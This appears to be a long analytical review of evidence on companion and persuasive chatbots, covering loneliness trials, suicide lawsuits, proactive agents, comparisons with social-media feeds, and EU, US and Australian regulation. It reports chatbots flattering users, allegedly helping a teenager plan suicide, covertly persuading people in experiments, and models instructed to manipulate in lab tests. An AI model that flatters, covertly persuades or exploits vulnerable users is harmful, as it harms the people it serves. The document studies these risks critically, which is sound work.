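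These results conflict less than they appear to. A pleasant conversation can make an evening less lonely without giving someone more friends. Chatbots also compare better with watching YouTube than with talking to another student. And the people in the trials may not be those with the most to gain, since a first-year student has hundreds of potential friends nearby, while a housebound widower may have none. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. This is weak evidence, but it makes a randomised trial with isolated older people worth running.

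Year-long studies haven't settled whether chatbots make people lonelier or lonely people seek out chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. On a single-question measure, increased use predicted greater loneliness later. On a broader measure, feeling disconnected predicted more use later, but use did not predict feeling more disconnected.

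*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured all three at the same time, so they can't tell which came first. Involvement at the first survey had only a very small, indirect link to wellbeing a year later.

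Overall, the evidence doesn't support selling chatbots as a lasting cure for loneliness. Most of the trials assigned five to ten minutes of chatbot use, so they provide little evidence about people who talk to one for three hours a day.

### Suicides and delusions

The most serious reports concern a few people, often very heavy users. In 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship. The company argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several others, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

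In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It said in a court filing that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been at risk for years beforehand. Other suits allege that GPT-4o, the model that received the sycophantic update of April 2025, caused delusions as well as deaths. Eight American states made similar allegations in October 2026.

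The New York Times investigation of that update found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some people in the group had come to believe they had made a great discovery or were in contact with a conscious being.

Transcripts can show that a chatbot said something dangerous, but not what would have happened if the person had never used it. If a chatbot helped a suicidal boy plan his suicide, it failed badly, whether or not he would have died without it. Newspapers and lawyers also rarely hear from people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend.

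In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT, though these groups may overlap. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

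These numbers are a good reason to make ChatGPT respond well to people in crisis, but they can't show that it causes crises. About 5% of American adults say in government surveys that they seriously considered suicide in the past year. If hundreds of millions of people confide in a product, many of them will therefore be suicidal, even if it has no effect on them or helps them. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in every 1,000, those errors would account for 800,000 of the 1.2 million. On the other hand, the count misses the many people in crisis who never mention it to a chatbot.

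A rising count wouldn't settle the question either, since people might have become more willing to confide in ChatGPT. OpenAI could learn more by releasing a new model to a random half of users first. It could then invite both halves to answer the same mental health questions outside the chat, where a model's tone is less likely to affect what people disclose.

### Agents that get in touch first

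Most of these chatbots wait for someone to open the app. But Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, can act through a user's accounts and start contact themselves. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* presents the two as direct rivals. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October.

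OpenAI says Dots are meant to get work done. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes its promise of finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask". Between tasks, a dot reads the apps its user has connected and looks for ways to help. When one early tester forgot to invoice a publication, his dot detected the missing invoice, prepared it and sent it once he approved. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that people on the $20 Plus plan have also had Dots since 2 December. Dots can sign in to websites, and Plus users in the United States can approve purchases inside ChatGPT.

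An agent that sends an invoice saves its user time, so its purpose differs from that of a companion app designed to prolong chats. OpenAI also has little reason to encourage pointless use, since subscribers pay a flat fee and, as Sam Altman told Ortiz, Dots need a lot of computing power. But an agent that stores details of a subscriber's accounts, contacts and habits is hard to replace, so she may keep paying even if she doesn't much like it.

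Dots and Muse also remove some practical obstacles to influencing people individually. The companion chatbot in the opening example had to guess from short messages sent after midnight that a woman was lonely. An agent that reads her email and calendar could see that her flatmate had moved out and her weekend plans had been cancelled. It could then time its messages and record what she did next.

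Neither company seems to have published how it decides whether an unprompted message was worth sending. If a company counts opened messages, its agent may learn to interrupt more often. Counting how often users approve a suggestion works better for invoices, but for purchases it could teach the agent to ask when people are tired and likely to say yes. A company could instead hold back a random share of these suggestions and ask users a week later how things turned out, including whether they regretted any purchases.

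## How far do the harms of feeds predict the harms of personal persuaders?

Many people who worry about persuasive chatbots reason from what happened with feeds. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Chatbot companies have the same incentives as the companies that run feeds.
2. A chatbot knows more about each user than a feed does.
3. A chatbot can write new material for her, while a feed can only choose among existing posts.
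4. Companies can test what works on her faster than before.
5. Chatbots will therefore do similar or greater harm.

The argument from feeds to personal persuaders is fairly strong for selling things and weak for changing votes. It also depends on the claim that feeds did harm because companies optimised them, which is at best partly true.

### The same incentives

The best objection to the comparison with feeds is that people choose an assistant because it is useful, and some pay for it. A subscriber who gets bad advice can leave, and a flat fee gives the company no reason to prolong her conversations. But most users don't pay, and ads now help fund the free version of ChatGPT.

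The incentives also depend on the kind of influence, because training on approval pushes a chatbot to agree with people rather than argue with them. Velez and colleagues, who ran the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, had a chatbot answer 437 of their users' opening messages again, this time with instructions to argue openly. A model that predicts which answers people like scored the open arguments 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert ones. A company that wanted its chatbot to campaign would probably have to accept less popular answers, and some owners might. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, but so clumsily that people soon noticed.

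Selling fits more easily into a conversation, because people often ask for recommendations. Some agents can already make purchases, and an agent that shops for its user may hardly need to persuade her. Suppose it shows her three suitcases out of fifty, all three from sellers who pay it a commission, and she approves one. She may never learn about a cheaper suitcase it left out.

### Knowing more about each person

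People tell chatbots things they would never post on social media. In the largest persuasion experiment so far, however, giving a chatbot personal data increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay add that data on voters are often incomplete or out of date, and that AI companies are unlikely to let campaigns use their chat records. These are good objections to fears about political parties, but they are less reassuring about an AI company that uses its own up-to-date chat records to sell its own products.

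People's trust in a personal persuader could matter more than the data it has about them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, describes a possible future where people defer to AI advisers whose biases advertisers can buy. It also describes the opposite possibility, that language models add almost nothing to what professional persuaders can already do. In the covert experiment, average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the four weeks before the arguments began. The arguments later moved people who trusted the assistant by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether trust makes people easier to persuade.

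### Writing as well as selecting

Simon and Altay reply that the internet is already full of misleading material that hardly anyone sees, because attention is scarce and people look for what fits their existing views. This is a good answer to the fear that AI will flood elections with fake articles, but a weaker one to concerns about a chatbot that addresses one person's particular doubts, since nobody had written that response before.

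A message written for one reader is also harder for outsiders to see. Thousands of people may see a misleading post, and any of them can object to it, but only the user sees what her chatbot told her. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could regularly send chatbots the same questions and watch for politicised answers. That would probably catch another case like Grok's, but not a chatbot that misbehaves only with users whose past conversations show they are vulnerable, because an auditor's new account has no past conversations. Auditors would need accounts with realistic histories, or real users willing to share theirs.

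Much of the harm on social media comes from other people, through insults, blackmail or photographs of parties the user wasn't invited to. A chatbot that talks with her one-to-one can't expose her to any of these.

### Testing faster

Personal persuaders mostly get less feedback to learn from than feeds do. Someone watching short videos may give a feed a hundred signals in the time she would take to send a chatbot ten messages. Writing more versions of a message doesn't make up for this, because each version needs its own test. Testing a thousand ads takes 500 times as many showings as testing two. A company can use a model trained on past results to discard most versions before testing, but feeds can do that too.

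A chatbot can give its company more informative signals than a feed can. If a user writes that she has taken out the loan the chatbot suggested, the company learns about an outcome that swipes on a feed would not reveal.

### Harm that nobody optimised for

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if optimisation was what made feeds harmful. Facebook seems to have worsened students' mental health even before it had a news feed, and hiding nearly all hostile political posts on X warmed people's feelings towards the other party by only about two points. The record of feeds is therefore a reason to expect optimisation to have small average effects, at least over weeks or months.

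A chatbot may be harmful even if nobody trained it to hold attention. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. They asked a random half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the others to give them up for one day. Those asked to stop for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations and saw other people more often, but their mood didn't detectably change. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants had asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, instead of a chatbot.

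The effect is small and uncertain. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Adjusting for this gave similar results. People who used AI for more hours a day didn't benefit more from stopping, although people who had used ChatGPT for longer did. If the effect is real, it probably comes from ChatGPT's convenience, which could lead people to call their relatives less even though it wasn't designed to.

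### The sceptics on elections

Simon and Altay mainly argue that changing votes is very hard, with or without AI. Campaigns and other groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections. Yet a review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. In a separate experiment, about 1.7 million voters received an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Most people vote according to loyalties they formed long before the campaign. Simon and Altay see the alarm about AI as part of a "cycle of technology panics" and think it distracts from more serious threats to democracy, such as stopping people from voting and intimidating election officials.

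*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per person persuaded, including the cost of getting voters' attention, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. In experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos and campaign ads, and in one experiment 57% of the chatbot's effect remained five weeks later. Campaigns could still reach far more people with ads. Newer models are more persuasive than the ones in this study, but that doesn't help campaigns reach voters who never start a conversation with a chatbot.

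*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) takes the sceptical position that AI is persuasive, but that turning this ability into influence outside experiments may be harder. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions than about a stolen election. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) agrees that AI caused no catastrophe in 2024 but warns that this "should not be mistaken for stability".

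The sceptics are probably right about general elections, at least for now, but their reasons apply less well to shopping and personal decisions. Voters hear from both parties, so the two sides' persuasion partly cancels out, whereas rival lenders all want a customer to borrow, even if each wants her to choose its own loan. Simon and Altay also cite research in which a 1% increase in advertising spending raised sales by only about 0.1%, yet advertising still provides most of Google's and Meta's revenue.

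Competition between persuaders may itself cause harm. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, describes a pessimistic view in which each side searches for, distorts or invents facts to feed its models, until facts lose their value. He doubts that their value will fall to zero. That seems right, but the competition could still do a lot of damage.

### Institutions and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, which will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. They see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform, and resilience as the "most neglected" defence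 against AI's risks.

They don't apply this to persuasion, and the bottleneck may be weaker there. A chatbot takes minutes to set up, and millions of people set up Meta's Muse within weeks of its launch. Courts, schools and regulators take years to respond. Slow institutions may therefore delay the defences more than the harm, which strengthens the case for resilience. A bank that holds a large, unusual payment for 24 hours protects its customer whether a chatbot, a scammer or an advertisement persuaded her to make it, and it can do so without seeing the conversation.

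### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

A persuasive chatbot can also do good. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they favoured by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Simon and Altay point out that these conversations didn't reduce belief in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

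This is good evidence that people respond to specific counter-evidence, even on subjects where they seem immovable, but not that chatbots naturally favour the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, and in their own experiments false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Whether a chatbot steers people towards true or false beliefs depends on what a company trains and instructs it to do. In ordinary use, someone who asks whether the moon landings were fake will usually get an accurate answer from a leading chatbot, while an engagement-based feed may show her whatever she is likely to react to. But the people who most need correcting may not ask. Simon and Altay expect conspiracy theorists to distrust chatbots, as they already distrust Wikipedia.

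### Attention: do chatbots replace feeds?

An hour with a chatbot might leave people better off if it replaced an hour of scrolling, but the evidence suggests that chatbots mostly replace other things.

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Because ChatGPT adopters differ from non-adopters, the economists compared households by how useful ChatGPT was likely to be to them, as predicted from their 2021 browsing. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT cut the share of browsing time spent on search by 18 percentage points and on news by 4, and raised the share spent on games by 10. They estimate that social media's share rose by 1.4 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

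These estimates also imply that leisure browsing rose to about 4.5 times its previous level, which is hard to believe and may mean that the method picked up other differences between households. The records also exclude phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Still, the pattern fits other evidence. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) cites studies in which activity fell on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, after ChatGPT's release but did not fall comparably on Reddit, perhaps because people also go to Reddit for company. A chatbot seems to replace a website more easily when people visit the site only for answers.

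### Polarisation: flattery or shared facts?

Chatbots could increase or reduce political division. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, flattery from chatbots made political attitudes more extreme. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes an extreme scenario in which people fear being manipulated by other people's AIs, so they let themselves and their children hear only material that matches their ideology, and society splits into isolated groups. If people with opposing views instead get the same accurate answers from the same few chatbots, they may at least disagree about fewer facts.

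Agreeing on facts may not make people like each other more, though. Simon and Altay note that fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but hardly change how people feel about a candidate. Flattery could affect hostility more, since it can confirm a user's contempt for the other side without any false claims.

Either effect is likely to be small while people mostly talk to chatbots about things other than politics. In late September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A chatbot also lacks the public audience that gives politicians a reason to write angrier posts. The larger risk may be that people choose a chatbot as they choose a cable news channel, because a company with a partisan audience would have a commercial reason to flatter that audience.

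### Adolescents: who is using what?

American teenagers have taken up chatbots faster than adults. In a survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 64% had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily. More than half of the daily users used one at least several times a day, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* reports that 24% of adults used chatbots daily in February 2026 and 51% didn't use them at all.

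Most of this use is practical. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 57% of teenagers had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for schoolwork, 47% for fun and about a fifth for news. *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows* (Jungco, 2026) reports that 12% had used AI for emotional support. Ben's Bites' *A survey of 1,458 US teens* lists ChatGPT as the most popular chatbot, at 59%, while 9% used Character.ai, the best-known companion service in the survey. Neither the 12% nor the 9% shows how many teenagers have an AI companion. Some people use Character.ai only for games and stories, and others treat ChatGPT as a friend.

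Chatbots "haven't come close to replacing teens' social media habits", according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. About one in five teenagers was on TikTok or YouTube almost constantly. ETCentric's *Pew Research* reports that the share who said they were online almost constantly fell from 46% to 40% in a year, though it had been 24% a decade earlier. A single year's fall doesn't show that chatbots contributed to it.

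The harms of feeds are a poor guide to what chatbots will do to teenagers. Feeds show a girl her classmates' holidays and can let strangers blackmail her, whereas a chatbot does neither but can give her dangerous advice in a crisis or become the only one she confides in. The main chatbot trials recruited adults, so they can't show how often either of those chatbot harms happens to a 14-year-old.

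### Measurements that would tell the two views apart

Most experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a conversation has started. Velez and colleagues argue that researchers should also measure how often persuasion reaches people in ordinary use. Another open question is whether small effects build up. Their seven surveys during the treatment period showed no sign of a growing effect, but eight weeks is short compared with the years people have spent on feeds. Several measurements would have different results depending on who is right:

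| Measurement | If feeds are a good guide | If the sceptics are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count sales pitches and political arguments in a random sample of ordinary chats | They are common and increasing | They are rare, or users leave when they appear |
| Turn off sponsored suggestions for random users, and ask everyone a month later about purchases they regret | People who still get suggestions regret more, especially if they were short of money | Regret is about the same |
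| Give people a flattering or a plain-spoken assistant for a year, and track their feelings towards both parties | The flattered group becomes steadily more hostile | Any difference is tiny or fades |
| Have people give up chatbots, and record all their phone use | Total screen time falls | The time goes back to feeds |
| Turn off companion features for some school year groups, chosen at random | Pupils sleep better and see friends more | Little changes |

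An experiment needs about 6,400 people in each group to detect an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Recruiting that many people is expensive for a university but easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The experiment would also need enough people who are lonely, in debt or very young to measure the effects on them separately.

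## What have laws and redesigns achieved?

Laws have cost the platforms a lot of money, but there is little evidence yet that they have made users better off. Meta has agreed to pay American states about $17 billion. The European Union has accused TikTok of addictive design but hasn't reached a final decision. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms, and early evaluations have found small effects. The rules for chatbots are newer, and nobody seems to have measured their effects.

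### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques (Article 5(1)(a)) or exploit certain vulnerabilities (Article 5(1)(b)). Both bans apply only if the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The companion chatbot in the opening example, which learned what late-night messages get replies from lonely users, would be a difficult case under either ban.

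Article 5(1)(a) covers only techniques that are subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. A chatbot's message that it has been thinking about what the user said last night is arguably deceptive, because it hasn't been. The word "purposefully" may not protect a company whose system found the message by trial and error, because the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind courts, accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to.

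A regulator would also have to show that the message appreciably impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision, and that she did something she wouldn't otherwise have done. The company's own tests could establish the change in behaviour, since they compare replies to this message with replies to a plain notice. But a good joke might increase replies just as much, so the tests don't show that the message impaired anyone's judgement.

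Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require a manipulative technique, but the exploited vulnerability must come from a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". Under the guidelines, loneliness isn't such a situation because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it could breach 5(1)(a). Article 5(1)(b) would cover a lonely 14-year-old because of her age, but probably not a lonely 35-year-old without a disability.

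Significant harm is probably the hardest element to prove. Under the guidelines, it can be psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. A suicide attempt would be enough if the regulator could link it to the chatbot, but a few nights of lost sleep probably would not. Because the law protects individuals, a company couldn't defend itself by showing that its average user was fine. In principle, Article 5 therefore suits harm that affects only a few people, but a regulator would first have to find them.

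Since August 2025, regulators have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None seems to have fined anyone under either clause. Some critics find the terms too vague for companies to follow, and others think the threshold for harm is too high. For companion apps, the second criticism seems stronger, since an app could waste hundreds of hours of someone's time without causing what a court would call significant harm.

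### TikTok and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, including risks to mental health, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can act against a careless risk assessment without proving that the platform harmed a particular person.

The DSA has clearly removed one feature. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a scheme that gave European users points for watching videos and liking posts, and made a binding commitment not to bring it back.

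In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok. In February it found that features such as endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called these findings "categorically false". Findings on the protection of minors followed in July, and findings on "rabbit holes" in November (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). A user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more of the same, and the Commission found that TikTok had neither assessed this risk properly nor done enough to reduce it. Officials said that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

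The European Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). TikTok calls the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

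Dropping viewing time as a ranking signal would directly address the case of the 15-year-old who lingers on diet videos without tapping anything. But TikTok would have much less information about people who rarely tap, so some of them would get duller feeds. Ranking by stated preference made Twitter feeds less angry in a simulation, and changes such as bridging-based ranking have had small benefits for adults, but nobody has published a test of whether either helps unhappy teenagers. Ranking by stated preference also wouldn't protect a girl who says she wants diet videos.

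A risk assessment will reveal harm to a small group only if the company reports the right statistics. The typical user might see one video about self-harm a month while one user in a thousand sees fifty a day, and the Commission would need the figure for the heavily exposed users. The process is also slow, as this investigation opened more than two years ago. Most companion apps have too few European users for these rules to apply.

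### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply to any business that deals with consumers online. It would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate people, and would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). This proposal and another, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026). Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments have taken a position on the Digital Fairness Act, and its rules would apply only a year after it came into force.

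The proposal would ban advertisers from using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, and from profiling people they know to be minors. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment was a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves this out. The omission matters because a system can use clock times and word counts alone to target lonely people. However, the proposed test for a vulnerable consumer includes any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair her judgement. That could include a recent bereavement, so the test covers temporary vulnerabilities better than Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act.

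The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 per person in the EU. The estimate includes lost time, so it depends on the value assigned to an hour of unwanted scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports the figure in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* and objects that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope and coherence. For businesses, the main cost would be redesigning their websites and apps within a year.

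### Design on trial in the United States

Section 230, a 1996 American law, largely protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Lawyers for injured teenagers therefore argue that design features such as endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and like counts harmed their clients, whatever the posts contained. On this theory, Instagram is a defective product, like a car with faulty brakes.

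| Case | Main claim | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles, March 2026 | Meta and YouTube negligently designed products that harmed a young woman | $6 million in damages, which the trial judge upheld in June; under appeal |
| New Mexico, March 2026 | Meta misled the public about children's safety | Jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million |
| Oakland, August 2026 | Meta built addictive features for children and hid the harm | Settlement of about $17 billion with 47 states |
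| Nine states' suits against OpenAI, June and October 2026 | OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't | Pending |

The Los Angeles verdict was for $6 million, which Meta takes in about every 16 minutes, so the verdict matters mainly because many other people have made similar claims. The New Mexico case supports the design theory less strongly because it depended largely on what Meta had told the public.

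The Oakland trial ended in its second week with a settlement. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and accept a "hard cap" on children's daily use, no push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and limits on features such as like counts, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). Clausen and Fernandez (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, take their slightly lower figure from court records. Either sum is about a month of Meta's revenue. The design changes could matter more than the money, especially if Meta introduces them in some states before others, which would let researchers compare teenagers across states.

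A jury in a case like the Los Angeles one decides whether a design contributed to one person's injuries, so it can compensate a rare harm that an experiment's average result would hide. Because the verdict concerns one person, it is poor evidence about teenagers in general. A settlement is no better as evidence, since companies often settle to avoid the risk of losing. Lawsuits have at least made public some internal research, such as Project Mercury.

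The main objection to the design theory is that choosing and arranging posts is a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. In 2024 the Supreme Court largely accepted this for feeds that apply a platform's own content rules, but it left open whether it also holds for feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Critics add that nobody would get hooked on endless dull videos, so the harm must depend on the content. These are strong arguments against a court telling Meta how to rank posts, but they are weaker against a limit on night-time notifications, which Meta could obey without removing or reordering any posts.

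Chatbot companies may be more exposed to liability, because their own models generate the text and Section 230 probably doesn't cover it. In the case over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge declined in 2025 to rule at an early stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech, and the later settlement left the question open. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, and the eight that followed in October also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

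### Companion chatbot laws

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. In New York, the chatbot must also remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that it isn't human. California requires these reminders, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. It also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

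An early version of the California bill would have restricted chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, but legislators removed this provision. The final law doesn't stop a chatbot from trying to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye, or a company from choosing replies by how long they keep people talking.

The crisis procedures target the few users in the most danger, so they are worth having even if they do nothing for the average user. They also have fairly few drawbacks, though a chatbot that sends everyone who mentions sadness to a crisis line would discourage people from confiding in it. The reminders look less useful. Most users already know they are talking to a machine, and someone who talks for 40 minutes five times a day might never see a reminder. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue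 that reminders could even make isolated people feel worse.

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of either law. From July 2027, companies in California must report how often they refer users to crisis services, but those figures won't show what happened to the users afterwards.

In November 2025 Character.AI went further than either law requires and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This protects teenagers who were becoming dependent on the chatbots but takes away a pastime from the others, and it works only if the company can tell who is under 18.

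### What Australia's age limit has done

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms that fail to do so risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Children can still watch YouTube videos without an account. Geraghty and Goldstein (2026), in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*, point out that YouTube couldn't personalise the feed for these children, so if personalisation causes much of the harm, the rule could help even those who keep watching. They also report that federal courts have at least partly blocked most similar American state laws on free-speech grounds.

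The Australian regulator, eSafety, is evaluating the rule over two years with Stanford University. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares a survey of more than 4,000 families just before the rule with a follow-up of about 1,000 of them three months after it took effect:

| Families with children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
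| Child uses social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child thinks most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child thinks those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent is unaware that the child used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using social media at all fell by only about a twentieth. Platforms seem mostly to blame. Half of the children who still had an account said the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had got their age wrong. Some activity moved elsewhere, as children used messaging apps and online games more often, and more of them used Pinterest.

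Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, but too few stopped using social media for this to show that it is harmless. If losing an account improved a child's mental health by 0.2 standard deviations and 10% of children lost theirs, the average would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations.

The change in what children believe about their peers is more encouraging. American students said they would need much less money to leave TikTok if others were leaving too, so a fall in the fear of missing out should make it easier for other children to leave. The decline in parents' awareness is a drawback, since a child who hides her account is less likely to tell her parents about a stranger who contacts her. All these figures are before-and-after comparisons without a control group, so the time of year could explain some of the changes.

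*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, reached a similar conclusion. It followed 408 adolescents from just before the rule took effect until about three months afterwards. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Daily use of social media fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16.

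These figures suggest the rule may have had some effect on the 14- and 15-year-olds. But the researchers' main test compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over it, who should be very similar except that the rule covers only the younger ones. It found no clear difference.

This test could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers planned for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, but very few policies change behaviour that much. The test also relies on platforms treating a boy of 15 years and 11 months differently from one of 16 years and one month, and software that estimates age from a selfie can't reliably tell them apart. A rule that removed most 13-year-olds could therefore produce no jump in use at 16. However, use among 12- and 13-year-olds held steady, which suggests that the rule didn't remove most of them, at least in the first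 three months.

Enforcement has since become tougher. Meta announced on 6 December 2026 that it had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s (The Straits Times, 2026, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*). The number of children affected could be lower, because one child can have several accounts or open a new one. In October, Australia was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). To win penalties, eSafety would have to prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, taking into account what those steps cost and how well they work.

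Australia's High Court could still strike down the country's social media ban for children. In November the court heard challenges to the law, including one from Reddit, as McGuirk (2026) reports in *Australia’s highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*. A government lawyer defended the law as a modest and justified limit on political expression.

### Laboratories' tests for manipulation

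An AI company can test a model before release and promise to add safeguards or withhold it if it proves too manipulative. Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its safety framework in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm "at severe scale".

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published tests in which about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, money or health with one of its models. When instructed to manipulate people, the model could change what they believed and did. But how often it used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict how well it succeeded, so a company that only counts tactics such as guilt trips in transcripts could misjudge the danger.

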